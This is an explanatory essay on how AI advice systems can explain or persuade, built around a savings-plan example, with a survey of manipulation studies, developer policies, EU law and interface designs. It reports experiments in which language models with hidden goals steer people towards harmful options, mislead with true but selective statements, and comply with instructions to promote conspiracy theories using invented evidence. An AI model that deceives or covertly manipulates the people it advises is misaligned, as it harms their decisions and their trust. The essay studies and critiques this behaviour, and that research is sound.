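They also distinguish two harms. Manipulation always causes "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to decide for herself. It causes "outcome harm" only if it changes her beliefs or actions to her disadvantage. If a false deadline rushes a saver into plan A, she has suffered process harm even if plan A was the best choice for her.

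The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report calls this distinction contentious in practice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also stresses secrecy, but says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly.

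In *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi define manipulative explanations, assuming that the user and the system have agreed on a goal. Under their definition, an explanation is manipulative if it is incorrect or biased, or if it serves a different goal, even if it is correct. They add that manipulation can work and do harm even when someone has declared it.

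Suppose the assistant's owner is considering four messages. The first, the full message, says that plan A earns about €258 more than plan B over three years, that the saver loses all the interest if she withdraws early, and that plan A comes first because of a commission. The second and third each leave out one of these facts. The fourth is the sales pitch under the label "Advertisement".

| Message | Akbulut and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Carli and colleagues |
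|---|---|---|---|
| Full message | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Unclear, because the owner still pursues a goal that isn't hers |
| Commission left out | Probably, because the aim is hidden | Yes, if she doesn't realise that the owner gains | Yes, because the owner's goal isn't hers |
| Loss of interest left out | Yes, if the omission is deliberate | Yes, because she doesn't understand the offer | Yes, because the explanation is biased |
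| Sales pitch with a label | Yes, because of the false urgency | Unclear, because she knows it is an advertisement | Yes, because the explanation is biased |

The message that leaves out the loss of interest is true but one-sided. If there is a 30 per cent chance the saver will have to withdraw the money just before the three years are up, plan A is worth €874 to her on average (0.7 × 1,249) and plan B €991. By relying on the message, she would give up about €117 on average.

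This omission counts as manipulation under all the definitions, but they don't clearly separate it from ordinary simplification. Hardly anyone fully understands a financial product, so the safety report's wording, taken literally, would cover most advice. "Biased" can describe almost any selection of facts. Akbulut and colleagues require the manipulation to be deliberate, but if an owner trains an assistant to get its recommendations accepted, the warning may disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

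A more practical test is whether the missing fact would have made the message less persuasive, and whether the owner left it out, or let training remove it, for that reason. Leaving out the formula for compound interest only simplifies the message, because the formula would not put anyone off plan A. But an owner who leaves out the loss of interest to keep sales up has manipulated the saver, who might never notice. Carli and colleagues describe a persuaded person as someone who can later reconstruct how she decided, and this saver could easily do so ("it paid more") without learning what she had missed.

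Some safety tests don't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", and reports success rates between 82 and 99 per cent for six models. These rates show how much influence a model can have, but an honest warning that changed someone's mind would also count as a success.

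### Steering people with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people get advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants imagined buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one over the buyer's budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription.

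Participants rated the options, talked to the model for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One version of the model had instructions to help them. Another had a hidden target. It earned 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. A third version had the same target and a list of established psychological tactics.

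| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral model | Hidden target | Hidden target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for purchases with the first two versions.) The list of tactics did not change how many people switched. When the model had the list and was advising on purchases, it invented information in only 3.9 per cent of its replies and used urgency in 3.0 per cent. A ban on invented facts and false deadlines would therefore have left most of the conversation unchanged.

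Most people found the manipulative models helpful. In the purchasing tasks, 13.2 per cent of those whose model had only a hidden target mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 28.9 per cent of those whose model also had manipulative tactics.

The choices were hypothetical, so a bad one had no consequences for participants. The study shows that a model with a bad goal can steer people, but not that hiding the goal made the model more effective, because it had no group in which the model argued openly for the harmful product.

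Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Some then discussed the matter with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one version it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and in the other it had instructions not to deceive or invent anything. A comparison group read cards that were also one-sided.

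The table shows how many people switched to the side that the model or the cards supported, among those who started on the other side. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Changed sides | Cards | Hidden goal, told not to deceive | Hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

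In finance and public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate made no reliable difference to how many. Health was the only area where the manipulative version clearly beat both the other version and the cards. Finance participants could also stake a real bonus of about a dollar on the strategy they had chosen. About 60 per cent did so after talking to either version of the model, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards.

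In the conversations about policy, the researchers found manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to use them and 8.8 per cent of replies from the other model. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it cast doubt on other sources of information or blamed another group. How often a model uses manipulative techniques is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences people.

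These results can't show how much of the influence was manipulation, because the measure includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. The low figures for health are also hard to interpret. The cards in that part of the study were unusually persuasive, and participants rated the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards.

Manipulation was also hard to recognise in the evaluation, even with written definitions. A second language model, used as a judge, classified 94.8 per cent of clear examples correctly but matched human labels on only 57.3 per cent of a set with many borderline ones. In a small sample of those harder cases, agreement was 0.15 between experts and the judge and about zero between experts and laypeople, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator scanning an assistant's messages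 for manipulation would face the same difficulty.

### Misleading people with true statements

An assistant's owner could promise that it will never say anything false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a promise might achieve. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

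| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was on average no more persuasive when it argued against the theories than when it argued for them. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. But very large changes of mind were more common towards the truth. With the unsafeguarded model, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

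Instructing the model to be accurate cut its power to mislead by roughly two thirds and left its power to correct about the same. In 14.8 per cent of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory at all, often because it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect.

It did this by "paltering", using true statements to create a false impression. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of these three experiments, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points. Danry's and Fan's experiments had shown that people struggle to reject well-explained falsehoods, but in these experiments people were misled by facts they could have looked up and confirmed.

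An accuracy rule takes little effort to adopt and is worth having, but it would probably do less for the saver. Someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory soon runs out of true evidence. But Plan A is a decent product, so a model can praise it truthfully at length without ever mentioning early withdrawal.

After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Late disclosure can therefore repair a belief, but it is less useful to a saver who has already committed her money for three years.

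### Is hidden influence stronger?

In a field experiment on political views, hidden persuasion had a much smaller effect than open persuasion. People often fear hidden influence most because they expect the opposite, believing they can resist persuasion that is open. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

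The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 per cent of voters and the open conversation about 21 per cent.

The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so this was not a clean test of hidden against open persuasion. The subject came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations in the hidden group, and 40 per cent of that group never encountered it. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, before it could fade.

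Missed opportunities only partly explain the low estimate. Adjusting for people who never received an argument doubled it, but only to 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations had the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Another test from the same project comes closer to isolating the effect of secrecy. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be positive about it in some cases and balanced in others. The positive version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect on basic income. The topics differ, but the comparison suggests that hidden influence is much stronger when people discuss the subject at length.

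Hiding a chatbot's intent may also make it less persuasive, because it has to hold back to avoid notice. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot that hid its intent sold fewer sponsored books than the one that simply tried to persuade. The chatbot in the voter study held back too, but participants in the hidden group were still slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, which gives companies a commercial reason for restraint.

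The evidence doesn't support the claim that hidden influence is stronger than open influence. The better objection to hidden influence is that people can't discount or answer it if they don't know about it. This objection holds even when the effect is tiny.

Purchases and medical choices may also be more exposed to AI persuasion than political views. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. Someone who consults a savings assistant has raised the subject herself, so every conversation is a chance to influence her choice. She asks because she has no settled view, and if Tomaino is right, she is less likely to argue back than she would be with a person. She may act within minutes, whereas a voter hears rival arguments before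 polling day.

A patient who asks about a treatment is in much the same position, and is often less able to check the answer. The weak results for health in the DeepMind evaluation came from invented supplements and a cautious model, so they provide little evidence of how a patient would respond to a persuasive system that she trusted.

### What developers allow their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised the spec around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value, human agency, is about making people better able to understand,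 choose and act for themselves.

A model could argue for plan A without violating either value, as long as the argument is truthful and helps the saver choose. If she asks why it recommended plan A, being truthful about what it does would seem to require it to mention a commission it knows about. These values support an honest account of the system, but they don't require the model to keep that account separate from its argument.

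The 2025 editions addressed one-sidedness more directly. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that models should avoid steering users with an agenda, and the Spec counted selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

The weak point is the company that builds a product on the model, because the company has an agenda and the savings assistant itself doesn't. OpenAI said users and developers could override most of the guidelines in the earlier edition, and under the new one developers still direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets. An instruction not to mention a commission is a hard case for such a system. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult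 ones.

OpenAI has also set limits on the worst uses. In an earlier edition of its rules, copied on CSDN, OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more specific about changing people's minds. Claude may share evidence, give arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also counts selective emphasis and technically true but misleading statements as deception, so it forbids the message that omits the loss of interest. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

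The constitution also says that the reasoning Claude shows should reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. This comes close to requiring Claude to separate its argument for a recommendation from its account of how it reached it. Claude may argue for plan A, but it may not present that argument as the way it reached its answer. Whether a model can follow this rule depends on how much access it has to its own reasons.

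Written rules are also a poor guide to what a model will do when its operator instructs it otherwise. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97 per cent of conversations, and 40.7 per cent of its claims were false. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made false claims more than 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21.4 per cent of conversations and lowered belief in the theories by an average of 14 points. Newer models have since replaced some of these, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and the rest shows that developers can build in much more resistance than most of them did.

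The companies separate persuasion from answers most clearly in their promises about advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI said that advertisements in ChatGPT would not influence its answers, and that it would label them and keep them apart from the answers. In February, Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of Claude and advertisers' influence out of its answers. But these promises cover only the companies' own chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies are starting to use AI sales agents, and a savings firm can build such an agent on the same models.

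### What EU law requires

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

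Akbulut and colleagues point out that this approach defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. It would not cover a false deadline that rushed the saver into the right plan. Hiding the loss of interest might well count as a deceptive technique, but it could cost her at most the €991 she would have earned from plan B, which a court might not consider significant. The ban also covers harm to groups, so the answer might differ if 100,000 savers lost an average of €117 each, or €11.7 million in total.

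Lawmakers have a reason to set a high threshold for prohibiting manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures against manipulation are likely to restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. A rule that penalized every one-sided sentence would also apply to a health service's chatbot that encouraged people to stop smoking.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act does require an account of the system. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision, which the organisation could not satisfy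 just by arguing that the decision was a good one.

A rejected loan applicant could use this right, but the saver could not, because nobody has made a decision about her. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, and a delay could also limit the right in practice.

The Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but this does little to reduce manipulation. The safety report says labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing it. People also cannot tell from the label who gains from the advice.

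The Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a standing explanation of how recommendations work. Article 27, which has applied to online platforms in general since 17 February 2024, with exemptions for small firms, requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, say why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. Putting the explanation in the terms and conditions keeps it separate from sales copy, but few customers will read it there.

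Such a general account can miss what decided a particular recommendation. A platform that used the savings program could reasonably list interest and access as its most significant criteria, since they supply nearly all the points, even though plan A came first because of the commission. The Act's definition of an online platform also mainly covers services that store users' material and spread it to the public, such as marketplaces and social networks. A private chat with the savings assistant would therefore probably fall outside Article 27.

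The saver might get more help from an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It forbids traders to leave out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to lead to a purchase the consumer would not otherwise have made. The loss of interest on early withdrawal is clearly such information, and the commission may be too. An omission can break this rule even if it involves no manipulative technique and causes no significant harm. The owner may still argue for plan A, but has to include the facts that count against it.

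## Interface designs that separate explaining from persuading, and how they test

A firm that has to tell savers the drawbacks of plan A can still put them where few people will look. A neutral tone does not solve the problem either. In Fan and colleagues' study, people who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers nearly as much as right ones. Designers have therefore tried changing what the screen shows and when.

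### Evidence without a recommendation

The most radical proposal is to leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares two hypothetical friends who give advice. Bluster announces an opinion, while Prudence helps people weigh their options and leaves them in control. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this approach "recommend and defend". In Miller's view, even an explanation of why the system chose A over B is persuasive, because it covers only A's strengths and B's weaknesses.

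Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", gives evidence for and against each option. A prototype for skin cancer lists seven possible diagnoses and puts the three most likely in bold. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at the other diagnoses in the same way.

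Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. This finding is a good argument for showing contrary evidence, but a weaker one for removing the recommendation, because the recommendation could serve as the early idea.

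Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach on 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a formula called weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here h is a price class and x is a feature of the house. If good kitchens were three times as common in expensive houses as in others (an invented figure), a good kitchen would add log 3 to the evidence for a high price. A negative value is evidence against the class.

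One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without a prediction. The model was wrong about half of the houses. The table shows discernment, calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
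| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Discernment, in percentage points | 8 | 5 | 22 |

Evidence on all three prices greatly improved people's discernment and took no longer to use. People struggled to make sense of the evidence for a prediction when they weren't told what the prediction was.

The benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. Compared with the prediction group, people with the full evidence agreed with right predictions about 7 points less often and with wrong ones about 21 points less often. If those rates stayed the same, people would make more correct choices with predictions when the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time, even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right answer.

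Evidence still persuaded participants when the system gave no recommendation. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price and opposed a high one. Participants followed the evidence, but the actual price was high. When all the evidence on a screen supports the same answer, it works much like a recommendation.

### Less favourable results

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such improvement. 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each stranger. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The score was the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, so lower was better. Someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25.

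| What people saw | Average score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation with that evidence below it | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in time was statistically significant. When people had to click to see the evidence, 63 per cent opened both sides every time.

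Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. People in Le and colleagues' study saw the evidence without asking for it, and each judged 12 houses described by six features, while Kornowicz's participants each judged four people described by 20. Kornowicz's model was also right in 15 of the 20 cases in the pool, or 75 per cent, which is close to the accuracy at which the advantage in Le and colleagues' study would have disappeared. The tasks are too different for this comparison to be more than suggestive.

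Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people demand before they say yes. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Two formulas separate a person's ability from her standard of evidence:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person accepts, and F is the share of false ones. Z converts each share into a distance from 50 per cent, measured in standard deviations. Someone who accepts 84 per cent of real themes and 16 per cent of false ones has an ability d′ of about 2 and a threshold c of 0. Someone who accepts 50 per cent of real themes and 2.3 per cent of false ones has the same ability but a threshold of about 1, because she demands more evidence.

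The threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. Showing evidence without a recommendation did not reliably change the threshold, but decisions took 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. Neither overall accuracy nor ability differed reliably between the groups.

People without AI were already very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16, so recommendations moved them closer to neutral by lowering it. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but whether it is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. A forensic analyst who accepts a match too easily may accuse an innocent person, while a doctor who demands too much evidence may miss a disease.

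### Adding the case for the rival

A less drastic design keeps the recommendation and also explains the rival answer. The saver would see a case for plan A beside a case for plan B, even if she had never thought of plan B. If both cases are fluent, she can't take fluency as a sign that one is right, so she has to compare their claims.

In Benk and Miller's experiment, one group saw a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations, but their threshold was still 0.21 lower than without AI. The alternatives did not undo the recommendation's effect, perhaps because people had already seen the AI's answer. With Kornowicz's design, which showed evidence on both sides below the recommendation, people took longer than with the recommendation alone and were no more accurate.

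Ordinary one-sided explanations can also do well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With a language model's explanation, people agreed with 89.2 per cent of correct predictions and recovered from 47.5 per cent of wrong ones. The figures were 68.3 and 36.2 per cent with explanations by experts, and 62.5 and 27.5 per cent with the prediction alone.

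LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to check an argument, so this result fits the finding that explanations help when people can check them. A second explanation is probably most useful when it gives the reader something to check that the first one left out, such as plan B's free withdrawals. But a language model can write an attractive case for almost any option, and adding a second case doesn't make judging easier if the reader can't verify either one.

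### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to delay the advice so that people think about the problem first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions of this, which they called cognitive forcing. People had to make a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. According to Miller, these designs slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least. Miller likens them to Bluster pausing before stating an opinion.

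*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports, in a review of earlier work, that cognitive forcing can make people accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong. A delay that reduces acceptance of right and wrong advice equally doesn't help people tell them apart. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate.

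Deciding first can also make people stick to their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who made an initial decision were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In another, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the advice before deciding.

People may also want to learn from the system. In a 2022 study of decisions about nutrition, people learned when they saw explanations without recommendations, but not when a recommendation followed their own decision. This suggests making people commit to an answer does not ensure they think about the explanation afterwards.

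### Giving people the evidence

Designers can also let people read the evidence behind an AI's answer. Sun's (2026) University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the fact-checking experiment from *Show me the evidence*. In it, 208 people saw an AI's verdict on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. They could open two documents in the same window before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

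One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. In all three groups, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Explanations therefore made little difference to how well people distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones when the evidence was readily available.

Participants who had an explanation were less likely to open every document. Between 55 and 57 per cent of them did, compared with 83 per cent of those without one. Across all groups, 64 per cent opened everything. In earlier studies, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to outside sources, so keeping the documents in the same window probably encourages people to open them.

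The task also encouraged reading. In early trials, people read the documents and often ignored the AI, so the researchers began asking whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true. They also limited people to five minutes per claim. A saver choosing a plan on her phone may read less carefully.

The people who most need access to evidence may benefit least from it, since participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less and the explanations more. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants then took statistics as a sign of credibility. A seller who chose the documents could exploit this by picking favourable ones with many statistics.

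Sun's thesis also gives a reason for separating an account of the system from more readable text. One of its methods explains a model's uncertainty by pointing to passages that agree or conflict. A version that stuck closely to those passages was more faithful to the model, but people rated a looser version more helpful. A designer with room for only one text has to trade some faithfulness for helpfulness, or the reverse.

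### Warnings inside the conversation

Other designers leave the persuasion in place and point it out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* introduced DISARM, an interface that does this during chatbot conversations. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a model for advice. The model had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions.

About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag beneath each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic (such as flattery), explained how it might work on the reader and identified the motive it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

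People without DISARM moved 15.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale towards the belief the model was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3 points. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no reliable effect. DISARM may have worked better because it explained what each reply was doing, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

DISARM's interface read the tactic and motive that the model recorded before writing each reply, a record it would lack in ordinary use. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also had no group that talked to an honest assistant, so it can't show whether warnings would lead people to reject good advice.

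A provider that is willing to be open needs no detector, because it can state its own commission next to the recommendation.

### The savings plan in four fields

The most literal way to separate explaining from persuading would be to give each its own field. One field would state what drove the recommendation, others would give the case for it and the case against it, and a note would identify who benefits. None of these experiments tests all four together. Kornowicz's screen comes closest, with a recommendation above evidence for and against it, but it has no note about who benefits.

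The experiments by Kornowicz and by Le and colleagues tested separating reasons for an answer from reasons against it. They did not separate explaining how the model worked from giving people reasons to accept or reject an answer, because both relied on the same evidence, which showed how each feature affected the model's estimate.

For the saver with €10,000, the four fields might look like this:

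| Field | Text under "We recommend plan A" |
|---|---|
| What decided this | Plan A scored 55 points and plan B 52, for interest, access and commission. Without the commission, plan B would have come first. |
| Case for plan A | If you leave the money for three years, plan A earns about €1,249. Plan B earns about €991. |
| Case against plan A | If you withdraw early, you lose all the interest. With plan B you can withdraw at any time and keep what you have earned. |
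| Who benefits | Plan A's provider pays us if you choose it. Plan B's provider does not. |

The owner can fill in the top field by rerunning the program without the commission. For a language model, this takes many runs. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes asking a model about systematically varied versions of the same decision in separate sessions, so that no answer influences the next. It turns the results into a four-level "reliance certificate" that indicates how far the support for a recommendation extends. Such a test could show that the model still recommends plan A when the saver's age changes, but not when the commission is removed.

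Even this screen persuades, because the heading recommends plan A before the saver has read anything else, and the case for the plan comes before the case against it. A saver in a hurry may stop reading at €1,249. If the owner put the commission note at the top instead, the saver might distrust plan A before learning that it could earn her €258 more.

The owner could also use length to favor plan A, by listing five advantages and one drawback or by burying the loss of interest in a long paragraph about withdrawal procedures. Requiring equal word counts would not solve this, because the owner could fill the case against plan A with trivial complaints about its app.

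The choice of facts has the largest effect. The screen omits the fact that plan B becomes the better choice once the saver's chance of withdrawing shortly before the end exceeds about one in five. It also compares only two plans. Suppose a plan C paid 3.9 per cent and allowed withdrawals at any time. It would earn about €1,216 over three years, only €33 less than plan A, and most savers would probably prefer it. Every sentence on the screen would still be true, but leaving out plan C would persuade more savers to choose plan A than any adjective would.

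To limit these effects, an owner could use the same template for every plan, state the break-even chance and let an independent reviewer choose the rival options. She could also swap the order of the two cases for a random half of savers. If that changed how many chose plan A, the order would be influencing their choices even though it has nothing to do with the plans.

### Effort, false balance and emergencies

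All of these designs except the DISARM tags ask people to read or think more, and people often avoid both. Miller expects studies to find that people choose the easier design and make worse decisions with it, and thinks designers may have to accept being less popular. Miller also replies that people may engage more when they control which options to explore, but Kornowicz's experiment gives this only limited support, given the share of participants who skipped evidence.

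An extra 10 to 20 seconds matters little when someone is about to tie up €10,000 for three years, but it is a serious burden for someone who makes hundreds of small decisions a day. Miller accepts that recommendations can be better when the stakes are low, time is short or the decisions are numerous.

A balanced layout can also mislead people when the evidence is one-sided. Suppose a mole has one feature that is 20 times as common in melanoma as in harmless moles, and three features that are each 1.5 times as common in harmless ones (invented figures). A list would show one point for melanoma and three against, so someone who counted the points would judge the mole harmless. But if the features are independent, together they multiply the odds of melanoma by 20 / 1.5³, or about 5.9.

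Designers can present evidence for and against without implying that the two sides are equal. The weight-of-evidence method that Le and colleagues used has a seven-step scale, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour", so a screen can show that one finding outweighs three others. This works only if the weights are right, as the misleading house-price evidence showed.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested whether evidence helps without a recommendation in emergencies. They had 35 trauma specialists decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The specialists made better decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not reliably improve their decisions. But decisions with the summary alone and with the recommendation added did not differ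 significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the recommendation helped. Neither kind of help slowed the specialists down.

The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, and some used it to check their own decision. Others thought it lacked nuance or might bias them. Choosing the right moment to show it would be harder during a real resuscitation, where information arrives unpredictably.

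An emergency warning may need to persuade as well as explain. "Stop. This is an adult dose and the patient weighs 12 kilograms" is an order with a reason that a nurse can check at a glance. Designers should not replace it with a balanced table. Someone who wants to keep explanation and persuasion separate can accept such a warning as an argument for stopping, provided that the system also accurately records what triggered it so that staff can review it later.

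### Which design suits which position

The four-field screen best serves people who want explanation kept apart from persuasion, because it gives the account of the system its own place. Evaluative AI serves them less well because it removes the recommendation but doesn't require anyone to disclose how the options and evidence shown were chosen.

For people who want to combine explanation and persuasion openly, the note about who benefits is essential, and DISARM shows how much more an interface could disclose. A firm could include such a note and still argue warmly for plan A. It would have less reason to adopt DISARM's tags, because they reduced persuasion as well as secrecy.

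Users can contest a recommendation more easily if they can open the evidence for it or read a case for the rival option. Deciding first gives them a view to argue from, though it may also make them stubborn. Evaluative AI gives them plenty of material, but because it makes no recommendation, its owner has no claim to defend. If the saver loses her interest, the owner can answer that the choice was hers. The four-field screen keeps the owner answerable for recommending plan A, but the saver can contest that advice only if she can also reply that she may need the money early and see the recommendation change.
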